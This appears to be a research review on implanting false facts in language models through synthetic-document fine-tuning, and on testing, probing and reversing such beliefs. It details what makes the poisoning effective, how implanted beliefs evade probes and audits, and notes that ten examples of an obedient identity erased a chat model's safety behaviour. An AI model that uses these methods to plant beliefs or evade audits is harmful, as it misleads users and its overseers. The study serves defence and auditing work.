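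### Holding to a claim under pressure

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models by telling them that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another test, the researchers asked the models to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. In a third, Claude spent four turns of a debate pointing out contradictions and arguing for the truth.

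Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept to it, though they abandoned some egregious claims. The warning about false training lowered belief only slightly, and in the debates, trained models often defended the claim with details from the universe context. The corpus had given them reasons for the claim, which a list of bare assertions would not have done. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* confirms that this training makes a difference. Its model that accepted any tagged claim abandoned claims more easily in long conversations than 25 models that had each learned one claim from 10,000 documents.

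The challenges matter because ordinary questions can't distinguish belief from pretence. When Slocum and colleagues told the original Llama to pretend that a false account was true, it scored well on open and multiple-choice questions, but its score fell when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Even this test may not be reliable, because in a smaller experiment reported on a forum, a model told to pretend that a false claim about honey was true still scored close to 100% after similar challenges.

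Letting the model reason for longer made almost no difference. The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and varied how much it reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer it still recalled the true temperature, 350°F, as a common recommendation, but chose 450°F. The researchers caution that current training may not teach models to use reasoning to question their own knowledge, so a future model might do better.

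### A law of gravity that the model uses and rejects

Newton's law makes gravity proportional to $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance, so doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. Under an inverse cube law it would fall to an eighth. This change of one exponent conflicts with a great deal of astronomy. For a planet on a circular orbit, a force proportional to $1/r^n$ gives an orbital period $T$ with

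$$T^2 \propto r^{\,n+1}$$

Mars is about 1.52 times as far from the Sun as Earth. With $n = 2$, its year should last $1.52^{1.5}$, or about 1.9 Earth years, which matches observation. With $n = 3$, it should last $1.52^2$, or about 2.3 Earth years. A universe context can explain why the planets still keep their familiar periods, but it can't cover every such conflict.

Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that assumed an inverse cube law of gravity. When given a physics problem, the model used the false law to calculate the answer. But when shown descriptions of both the true and false laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it recognised that gravity doesn't follow an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues also found that their model used the false law to solve problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that asserted it.

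The model could calculate with the false law, so it had done more than memorise a sentence. It also retained the true law, and the wording of the request determined which one it used. We might expect this if training on physics texts changed the model's answers to physics questions but had less effect on how it evaluates disputed claims.

Both tests made the truth easier to find. Wang and colleagues displayed the correct law, and a request for errors implies that the text contains some. But the same request usually failed to bring out the truth when the implanted claim was more plausible, so its wording can't be the whole explanation.

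### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. They counted an implantation as successful when the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Training on documents had a high success rate for all but the most egregious claims.

Prompting also achieved high rates, but prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged. A standard probe therefore seems to detect what a model treats as true in the current context, which may differ from what it would output after a challenge. A reversed probe reading is weaker evidence than it first appears that the false claim has permanently replaced the true one.

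The researchers then tried a harder test, *adversarial probing*. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and collected 20 more that they didn't implant. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The standard probe had learned only from ordinary facts, but this one could learn whatever distinguishes implanted falsehoods from the truth. The researchers implanted true claims as well so that the probe couldn't simply detect whether a claim came from synthetic documents.

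The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed every claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Those three are the best evidence in the study that a false claim can replace a true one, since the model had probably learned the real events. But they are only three claims in one model, and the test rules out only a signal that a linear probe can find in layer 15.

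For the claims that the probe did identify, it may have picked up how the synthetic documents presented them rather than a surviving belief in the truth. Slocum and colleagues examined one probe with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks hidden states into more interpretable features. The probe relied on features for truth and falsity, but also on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also contained more words that express surprise than web text does. Rewriting the documents without those words would help to test this explanation.

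### Variety, consistency and quantity

To find out what makes the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues varied how many different prompts they used to generate them, while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Variety hardly affected the answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased how far the claim carried over to indirect ones.

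One likely reason is that varied documents connect the claim to more subjects. Paraphrases repeat the link between cakes and 450°F, while a repair manual, a recipe and a supplier's catalogue also link that temperature to oven parts, cooking times and prices, connections the model needs to estimate a maintenance budget.

The researchers also had Claude improve a set of poor documents one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the universe context or more direct in stating the claim produced large gains. Making them more realistic helped much less.

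Belief was equally strong whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened it somewhat. These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that models favour claims in formal text. However, their documents contradicted one another, so a model could use style to choose between claims, whereas these documents all made the same claim.

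Models usually began to believe a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and adding more documents helped most with egregious claims. For the same amount of training, repeating a smaller set of documents instilled the more plausible claims about as well as using a larger set. For one egregious claim, however, belief on open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000.

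### Measuring plausibility in advance

The four classes rest on the researchers' own judgement, so they also looked for a measure that could predict success. The model's own plausibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were a weak predictor. A better one was the probability that the original model gave to the false option in questions that offered both versions. For a question with two options, this probability depends only on the answer preference $\Delta$:

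$$\frac{p_{\text{false}}}{p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{false}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

The false option has a share of about 5% at a preference of +3 and 50% at a preference of zero. The researchers averaged the logarithm of this share over the questions for each claim. This average explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests.

Part of that relationship is automatic. A more plausible claim starts with a higher score, so it will also end with a higher score even if training adds the same amount to every claim. The result helps predict a claim's final score, but it doesn't show how much plausibility contributed to the change.

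Across several families of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in six implanted claims stayed level or rose as models became larger and more capable. Telling a model about the method had no effect on its belief, whether it was trained beforehand on an article about synthetic documents or given the article in its prompt.

### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether warnings would protect the model by adding a notice to every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false account and identified which parts were wrong. Both notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked directly, the model could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still changed its answers.

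A different kind of label did protect the model. The researchers trained it on conversations that began with the false account and an instruction to pretend that it was true. When they tested the model without this instruction, it no longer gave the false version. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

A simpler reason may be that, with the account and the instruction in the prompt, the original model already gives the false answers a high probability, so the errors are small and training changes little. (Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed their instructions before training, so their models had to learn the false answers themselves.) But this can't explain everything, because the longer notice also made the false claims predictable and offered little protection. The instruction to pretend worked less well in documents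 than in conversations.

### Effects on neighbouring beliefs in smaller models

A small study posted on a forum examined how training a model on a false claim affects related beliefs. It used versions of Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on three claims that Wang and colleagues had classed as egregious. The related statements were ones that the false claim should make more likely, such as a statement about changes to school science lessons after the discovery of a planet. A truth probe trained on Spanish translations scored each statement between 0 and 1.

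| False claim | Model | Change in the claim's score | Change in related statements | Change in their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice on baking cakes | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Wrong advice on baking cakes | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet in 2024 | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| A new dwarf planet in 2024 | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematical results depend on location | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
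| Mathematical results depend on location | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the smaller model, training on each of the three claims raised the scores of related statements but also changed unrelated beliefs. In the larger model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, and only training on the mathematics claim clearly raised the scores of related statements.

The scores before training suggest that the probe worked poorly for some of these claims. In the 3B model, the dwarf planet claim scored 0.94, which left almost no room for an increase, and the claim that mathematical results depend on location scored 0.68, which is far too high for something so absurd. Each group also contained only 20 statements.

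Training on the false claims also reduced the average gap between plainly true and plainly false statements in the 8B model, from 0.88 to 0.67–0.78. Refitting the probe didn't remove the effect. Two control datasets of ordinary dialogue left the gap unchanged, but a control dataset of mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75. Training on unfamiliar material can therefore have a similar effect even when the material contains no false claims.

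### Why a consistent falsehood is easier to learn

Krestnikov's experiments on mathematics help to explain why consistency matters so much. His idea came from the *minimum description length* principle, which prefers the model $M$ that gives the shortest total description of the data $D$:

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the length of the data once we have the model. An outcome with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to describe. If a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of 12, describing it takes about 3.6 bits, and every problem needs that many bits again. A rule that produces all the wrong answers has to be learned only once. The truth should therefore have an advantage over random errors but not over a consistent false rule.

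As described earlier, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models modestly favoured correct solutions when the errors were random, but not when one consistent rule produced them. He also replaced names consistently in Wikipedia text, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and trained models on equal amounts of original and altered text. These models similarly showed no preference for the original, favouring it in only 46% to 49% of paragraph pairs.

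Frequency then determined which solution the model preferred. When 60% of the mathematical solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs.

The description-length explanation itself did worse. If it were right, a false rule that took more space to store should lose more ground to the truth. Krestnikov tested rules that multiplied two numbers correctly and then added an error from a table with $L$ entries:

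$$a \cdot b + T[\,|a| \bmod L\,]$$

With a one-entry table the error is always the same, while with 64 entries the model has to learn 64 different errors. The correct answer's share should have grown with the size of the table, but it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% at 1, 4, 16 and 64 entries. He has withdrawn his earlier claim that the preference for truth depends on the length of the false system's description, and now treats compression only as a motivation for the experiments.

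The evidence for predictability is stronger. In the experiment where a learnable pattern reduced the correct answer's share, the pattern depended on one digit of the problem. When it depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the correct answer's share in a 474-million-parameter model was about 49%, close to what copying would give. The drop in the one-digit case might still partly reflect lower confidence in the correct answer rather than a shift toward the specific false one.

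These results suggest that next-token training offers little protection against a consistently repeated falsehood. They fit the large gains that Slocum and colleagues saw when their documents stopped contradicting the universe context. But Krestnikov's models learned the true and false versions together, from scratch, so his results don't show how strongly a trained model's existing knowledge resists a new claim, which is probably what plausibility measures. The inverse cube law is as simple and consistent as any of his false rules, and 40,000 documents agreed on it, yet the model could still identify it as false. The law conflicted with so much else the model had learned that agreement among the documents was not enough.

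## Whether a false fact reaches decisions and summaries

People use language models for summaries, recommendations and choices as well as facts, so a falsehood does more harm if it affects those too. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on varied synthetic documents used false claims in practical tasks, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a model that used one in a debugging task. Tian and Rizoiu tested much cruder text, repeated sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They measured whether models gave the false capital and whether they acted on it.

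### A board with eight cities

In the game *Guess the Capital*, a rule picks one of eight city cards as a country's capital, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, each about a group of four cities. The model doesn't see the whole board, and nothing in its training text or prompts mentions the game. Because the rule is fixed, the pick can change only if the model's answers change.

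Here is an invented board for France that follows the researchers' design. A 1 means that the question names that city.

| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Berlin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Madrid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oslo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cairo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
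| Tokyo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lima | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Question 1 asks whether the capital of France is one of Paris, Madrid, Oslo and Tokyo. A model that answers every question correctly produces 1010101, the row for Paris. The rule, called the *decoder*, picks the card whose row differs from the seven answers in the fewest places.

Any two rows differ in exactly four places. If the model wrongly answers no to question 5, its answers are 1010001, which differs from the Paris row in one place and from every other card's row in at least three. The decoder therefore still picks Paris, and it corrects any other single mistake in the same way.

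The right answers to questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 depend on whether the capital is Paris or Berlin. The other three questions have the same answer for both cities. Berlin can beat Paris only if the model gives Berlin's answer to at least three of those four questions, or if it does so on two and Berlin wins the tie-break, which uses the model's confidence in its answers.

To get each answer, the researchers compare the probabilities of "true" and "false" as continuations. Let $\ell(S)$ be the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false" when the question names the group $S$. They also ask about the four remaining cities, $S^c$, and combine the two results:

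$$p = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ell(S) - \ell(S^c)\right]\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and the answer counts as yes if $p$ is at least one half. The subtraction cancels any constant bias towards "true".

### Direct answers and game choices

The main experiment used 1,000 false statements per country and five training runs for each of eight models, with matched truthful controls. The models almost always favoured the false capital when a direct probe compared it with the true one, but they seldom chose it in the game.

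| Model | False capital, direct probe | False card, control | False card, false training | Correct card, control | Correct card, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
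| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

Training on false statements raised the share of games that ended on the false card by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the control. Even when the false text was increased to 4,000 statements per country, the six models tested picked the false card in only 5.3–19.6% of games.

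### Error correction or surviving knowledge

The decoder's error correction accounts for some of this gap. Tian and Rizoiu tested the same 0.5B models in four ways. The models favoured the false capital 100% of the time when choosing between two names and 94.5% of the time when choosing among eight. They took the false side of a single separating question 42.4% of the time, and ended on the false card in 21.3% of full games. The largest drop, from 94.5% to 42.4%, therefore comes before the decoder is applied.

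A rough calculation shows what the decoder adds. Suppose a model takes the false side of each separating question with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that it does so at least three times out of four is

$$4q^3(1-q) + q^4$$

For the falsely trained 0.5B models, $q = 0.424$ gives a predicted rate of about 21%. The truthful models took the false side about 28% of the time, which gives about 7%. Both predictions are close to the measured rates, but partly by luck, because the calculation ignores ties and the other six cards. Error correction greatly lowered both rates but left the difference between them at about 14 points. It had a larger effect on the difference in the 1.5B models, where a rise of about 7 points on single questions became a rise of 4 points in the game. False choices still rose when the researchers decoded from only three questions, which leaves no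 room to correct errors.

Most of the gap thus lies between naming a capital and answering questions about groups of cities. Such questions are hard for small models whether they were trained on true or false facts. If false training had completely reversed the 0.5B model's answers, the model should have chosen the false side about 72% of the time, as often as the truthful model chose the true side. It moved about a third of the way to a complete reversal. The 1.5B model moved about a tenth of the way, choosing the false side 21.2% of the time compared with about 14% for its controls.

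This is decent evidence that the 1.5B model still held the true capitals. Its answers matched them on nearly four fifths of single separating questions, which could hardly have happened without some stored link between France and Paris. But the training text for these two models kept 465 true statements about each country alongside the 1,000 false ones, so training had also repeated the truth. In single runs without those true statements, the false card still gained little. Compared with the disagreement between two truthful models, an extra 4.2% of boards switched from the true card to the false one for the 0.5B model and an extra 1.5% for the 1.5B model, while an extra 8.9% and 10.0%, respectively, switched to some other card.

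The rarity of false choices is weaker evidence, because models often fail to use new facts even when no older fact competes with them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six models biomedical and academic facts that were almost all new to them. The models recalled at least 97% of these facts, but correctly answered only 5–18% of questions that required chaining two facts, such as which drug targets the gene expressed in a given tissue.

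The model seems to fail at routing the fact to the layers where it would be used. Dai and colleagues copied the hidden state at the entity's name from one layer of the 7B Qwen2.5 model into another, and the model's score on the biomedical chains rose from 12% to 50%. Copying a state from an unrelated fact raised it only to 19%. They used the correct answers to choose the most effective layers, so 50% is an upper limit. Still, the fact was in the model, at layers that the two-step reasoning didn't use. The same could be true of a false capital that a model learned from a few sentence patterns.

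Facts from a model's original training also differ in how usable they are. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave every continent an arbitrary animal and trained models on a fictional emblem for some of its places, so that Italy and Paris both had the crab. They then asked for the emblem of a place left out of training, such as Munich. Across 70 relations like this one, success depended less on how well the model could recall the original facts than on how well a linear classifier could read them from the hidden state at the place's name. The correlation between success and this readability was between 0.87 and 0.92 within each of 11 models. Whether a model answers a direct question about a fact correctly therefore doesn't establish what else it can do with that fact.

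A model's behaviour can also diverge from its knowledge without training on false facts. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) put falsehoods about 25 facts into a model's prompts. The model left the falsehood uncorrected for 18 facts when a question assumed it while asking about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France", but for only three when the prompt stated it openly. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) similarly found that models doing routine tasks let pass false claims that they corrected in isolation.

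### When the model writes the false capital first

Tian and Rizoiu also asked their models for facts about a country's capital, such as the currency used there. One falsely trained 1.5B model gave the euro for France when asked for only the answer, but wrote London and then pound sterling when asked to name the capital first. Across 231 such questions, three falsely trained 1.5B models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they answered directly. Their truthful counterparts never made this mistake.

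The direct question is easier to get right because the model can recall that France uses the euro without considering its capital. Only four of the questions also passed the researchers' stricter checks, which required the truthful model to answer correctly in both formats, and all four came from one trained model. The result shows how a false fact can enter a longer answer, but not how often this happens. It suggests that a model that reasons in writing could be more prone to this error than one that answers immediately.

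### Correct answers that accompany changed choices

The opposite mismatch also occurs. With 500 false statements per country, the two smaller Qwen2.5 models still passed the direct probe in 15 of the 33 cases mentioned earlier, so an auditor who asked only the direct question would have found no problem with those facts.

Each case covered 25 boards. In the 0.5B model, 63 boards switched from the true card under truthful training to the false card under false training, and 26 of them involved countries that had passed the direct probe. In the 1.5B model, 18 boards switched, and 12 of them involved such countries. For these countries, retraining on the true text with a different random seed produced only about 3 such switches in the 0.5B model and 1.5 in the 1.5B model.

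After subtracting this background, the 0.5B model switched to the false card on 6.1% of boards for facts that passed the probe and 6.6% for facts that failed it. The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, so the direct verdict was almost useless for predicting the decision.

The preference margin helps to explain this. Tian and Rizoiu subtract the true answer's average log-probability per token from the false one's, which is the reverse of the answer preference defined earlier, so a negative value favours the truth. For facts that passed, the 0.5B model's margin moved from −18.4 to −0.15 *nats* (units of natural logarithm) per token. If both names are single tokens, the odds in favour of the true capital shrank from about 100 million to one to about 1.2 to one, but still favoured it. For facts that failed, the margin moved from −16.4 to +0.30. Training had shifted the margins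 of both groups by almost the same amount, although they finished on opposite sides of zero.

Auditors would do better to look at the margin instead of the verdict, but the margin did not reliably predict which countries would see switches to the false card in the game. Its correlation with those switches ranged from −0.63 to +0.77 across settings and runs, each of which covered only 11 countries. Later training on the true capitals produced a similar split between direct answers and choices, restoring the direct answers more reliably.

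A model can also write the falsehood while scoring the truth higher. In a smaller experiment with 128 false statements per country, Llama-3.1-8B asserted a false capital 17 times when asked for the city, and in ten of those cases the true name had the higher score. None of the three models tested ever wrote the true capital while scoring the false one higher. Under a rule that accepted complete assertions as well as bare city names, Llama gave 6 of 12 false capitals when asked for a city and 11 of 12 when asked for a sentence.

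### Wrong choices that match neither answer

Training on false facts made every model less accurate in the game, usually by more than the increase in false choices. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. The rest of the drop came from Gemma choosing cities that the training text had never named as that country's capital.

The board above shows how a mixture of true and false beliefs can produce a choice that looks random, without any general confusion. Suppose the model gives the Berlin answer on questions 1 and 2, the Paris answer on questions 5 and 6, and the correct answer on the other three. Its answers are 0110101, which is two steps each from Paris, Berlin and Cairo. If it then makes one unrelated mistake on question 4, Cairo becomes the single closest match.

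The 0.5B Qwen2.5 model fits this account. Its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on separating questions, where the altered fact changes the answer, but rose slightly, from 73.1% to 76.2%, on questions that put both capitals on the same side.

Gemma is an exception. In the experiment with 128 statements, its accuracy fell more on the other questions (from 89.3% to 70.2%) than on the separating questions (from 86.8% to 73.7%). The false card made up about a quarter of its mistakes after both false and truthful training. Gemma seems to have become generally worse at answering questions about groups of cities, so its large loss in the game is weak evidence about the stored capitals.

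### What the truthful control reveals about general damage

Tian and Rizoiu used the same kind of control for the MMLU exam results mentioned earlier. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on text that gave Spain's capital as either Beijing or Madrid, and others on text that put the spleen on either the wrong or the correct side of the body. The table gives the share of 14,042 exam questions that each version answered correctly.

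| Training subject and exam format | Original model | Truthful training | False training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, no worked examples | 77.35% | 73.28% | 72.97% |
| Spleen, no worked examples | 77.35% | 69.56% | 69.35% |
| Capital, five worked examples | 72.07% | 73.24% | 72.08% |

In the first two rows, more than 90% of the loss also appeared in the model that had learned nothing false. For the capital, the remaining loss was 0.31 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.86 points to a gain of 0.24.

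The last row shows the opposite problem. The falsely trained model scores about the same as the original but 1.16 points below the control, a loss that chance variation among the questions can't easily explain. Even this result is fragile, because training runs differ so much. When the researchers repeated the capital experiment with the same text and new random seeds, one truthful control scored only 61.07%, more than 10 points below its falsely trained counterpart, a gap that can't reasonably be attributed to the false belief about Beijing.

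Continued training doesn't have to reduce performance this much. The models in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) stayed within one percentage point of their original average across 13 tests. The repetitive text that Tian and Rizoiu used is a more likely cause of the drop than further training itself.

The exam also failed to detect the false fact. Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and two of those ask about its location. The falsely trained model answered both correctly, although it favoured the false position in all 12 of the researchers' own comparisons. Similarly, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that altering 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to insert false biomedical facts, while performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same.

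### Arson arrests in the Australian bushfires

Real misinformation usually contains more than one error. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, social media posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The story spread overseas, and AAP's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* traces part of its reach to a tweet by Donald Trump Jr. But according to the police release, which appears in The Beagle's *Police take legal action against more than 180 people* (2020), police had taken legal action against 183 people for bushfire-related offences, and some had received only cautions. Police had charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

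Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the misleading Facebook posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text in the same positions, with 100 passages among 256,000 tokens. They gave three models from each condition 12 requests each for summaries, opinions and public briefings. The model is named Qwen3.5 in the paper's main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in its appendix, so its size is uncertain.

After fine-tuning on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers claimed arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answered requests that didn't mention arson. Requests for a briefing produced the claim most often, in seven of nine answers. The three runs on the false posts varied a lot, from 2 to 8 answers out of 12, but no control run produced more than one.

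Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a check that searched for the false number would have missed more than half of the answers. The corrected posts mostly taught the models the right legal category, but 18 of 36 answers gave a wrong number of people charged, about as many as after the false posts.

### Separating the story from the number

The posts had changed both the count and the legal wording, so the researchers wrote new passages that varied them one at a time. For each condition, they asked three trained models four questions.

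| Count in the passages | Legal wording in the passages | Answers that assert arson arrests | Answers that give 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Training on the arrest wording taught models the arrest story even when the text gave the correct count, while training on the inflated count taught them only the wrong number. The arrest wording also displaced the accurate description. In at least half of their answers, models trained on the other wording said that police had charged people, but models trained on the arrest wording never did. On the 12 earlier requests, the arrest claim appeared in 14 and 16 of 36 answers after training on the arrest wording and in none after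 training on the other wording. This is a small experiment on one claim, but the effect of wording had the same direction in every training run.

The number was also the less durable part. Partway through training on the original posts, the models gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies when asked how many people police had charged over deliberate fires. By the end, they did so in only three. Tian and Rizoiu then used each reply to decide whether the count exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true count of 24 exceeds neither, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 over the same period, mostly because the models had switched from 183 to 133.

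They conclude that the models kept the gist that the count was large. The neutral control makes this less certain, because models that hadn't seen the false posts often answered 133 too, and their wrong decisions rose from 55 to 68. Models trained on the false posts made 23 more wrong decisions than the control at the earlier point and 18 more at the end. Some of the harm remained after the models lost the exact number, but the increase over time came from something the two kinds of training shared.

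A prompt that explained the difference between charges and other legal action was enough to suppress the arrest story. None of the 12 answers from the models trained on false posts said that anyone had been arrested for arson, although three still gave the wrong number of people charged.

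## Recovering the original facts and protecting them

The prompt that explained the legal categories suppressed the arson story without changing the models' weights. Further training changes the weights, but it can also test whether fine-tuning hid a fact or erased it, as long as the new training data doesn't contain the answer.

### Retraining on half of the facts

In a test of this kind, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, 2025) generated 200,000 fictitious people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on questions and answers about the same people. The model learned to answer the questions almost perfectly.

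Next they trained the model on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps and later rose only to about 20%.

The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps answered nearly 100% of the held-out half correctly, and the copy from the end of training answered 96% correctly.

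The retraining must have restored the model's ability to use facts that were still in its weights. It can't have taught the model these answers, because one invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Easier scoring can't explain the recovery, since the recovered answers had to match in full, while the 10% figure required only the first token to be correct.

Zheng and colleagues describe the loss as a failure of *task alignment*, the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. They saw something similar with refusals. Training the Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusing harmful requests then restored the score to about 99%.

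However, the facts about the 20,000 new people didn't contradict anything the model had learned about the first 100,000. The experiment shows that a large drop in accuracy can leave facts almost untouched, as Palit and colleagues also found when they removed one direction from a weight update. It doesn't show what happens to a fact when the model is trained on a different answer to the same question.

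### Recovering facts that researchers tried to remove

Researchers have used the same split to test *unlearning*, training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes an attacker who retrains the model on some of the removed facts and then tests it on others. The two groups must be independent, so that the model can't infer the second from the first. Because the unlearning covered both groups, retraining on the first may undo whatever was hiding the second.

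*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that recovery methods often bring back unlearned facts without adding new knowledge. For five unlearning methods, answers to questions that required several steps of reasoning were usually easier to recover than answers to direct questions. But unlearning differs from training on a falsehood because it mostly makes an answer less likely without teaching a rival answer.

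Knowledge editing does give the model a competing answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) tests whether removing a small part of the edited weights restores the original. The researchers learned a single *mask*, a choice of which weights to remove, from one set of edits, then applied it to edits of other facts. According to O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, removing under 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of these edits when they were made with ROME and MEMIT.

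One mask can hardly contain the original answers to many facts it was never fitted to, so the reversals are good evidence that a contradicted fact can survive in a model. But fine-tuning on a corpus changes much more of the model than these two methods do, and it repeats the false claim many times. A reversal also required only that the original answer become more probable than the new one, so the model might still have written something else.

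### Training without the falsehood, and training on the truth

Tian and Rizoiu tried to repair models that had learned false capitals from a corpus. They first used *replay* of background text, which means training the models further on unrelated statements and leaving out the false ones.

In one study, researchers took 1.5B Qwen2.5 models that had been trained on misinformation and trained them for 2,048 more steps on geography statements that excluded the affected countries. The number of answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165, with an increase in every run. The extra statements didn't restore the original facts, though the increase may only mean that the models learned to begin with a place name. Fresh background text did no better in smaller tests. Afterward, Llama still asserted the false capital in 11 of 12 sentences, and Gemma did so in all 12.

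Training on the true statements worked much faster than replay. In the same Qwen study, the models favoured the true capital in all 165 direct comparisons after 512 steps of this training, compared with 9 of 165 after an equal amount of replay.

In one study, false statements had completely replaced the true ones, and each false capital was the true capital of another country in the set. After 2,048 correction steps, the models favoured the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons. But in the capital game they picked the correct card only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight cards. Models that had trained only on true statements scored 88.4% after the same correction.

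When correction began, the models still picked the correct card in 81.1–93.5% of games, so the damage to their decisions came during the correction. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the facts but not the decisions built on them, which is misleading because it implies that the decisions were already damaged.

Residual misinformation about the capitals can't explain the damage either, since only 25 of 825 games ended on the false card. The corrected models answered yes to about half of the questions about groups of cities, whether or not yes was correct. They had apparently lost the ability to answer such questions.

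To find out whether the earlier false training was responsible, the researchers compared correction with replay in both the falsely trained models and the truthful controls. For each group, they subtracted the percentage of games with the correct card after replay from the percentage after correction. They then subtracted the controls' result from the falsely trained models' result, which removes the effect of extra training and any harm that correction does to a model with no false training. The results in the three runs were −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points. False training therefore made the later correction much more damaging in this study, but it is unclear how general this is. When the false training also included true statements, the difference was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. In the Llama models, correction also damaged the truthful controls.

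Some trace of the false capitals survived even when correction mostly worked, so correction may hide a falsehood in much the same way as false training can hide a truth. In the study that had kept true statements, the falsely trained models and the controls both favoured the true capital 98.8% of the time after correction. But the true capital's median lead over the false one was only 4.5 to 5.1 in log-probability for the falsely trained models, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 for the controls. When told to use the false capital in the game, the falsely trained models chose it on 125 of 165 boards and the controls on 72.

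### Telling recovery from relearning

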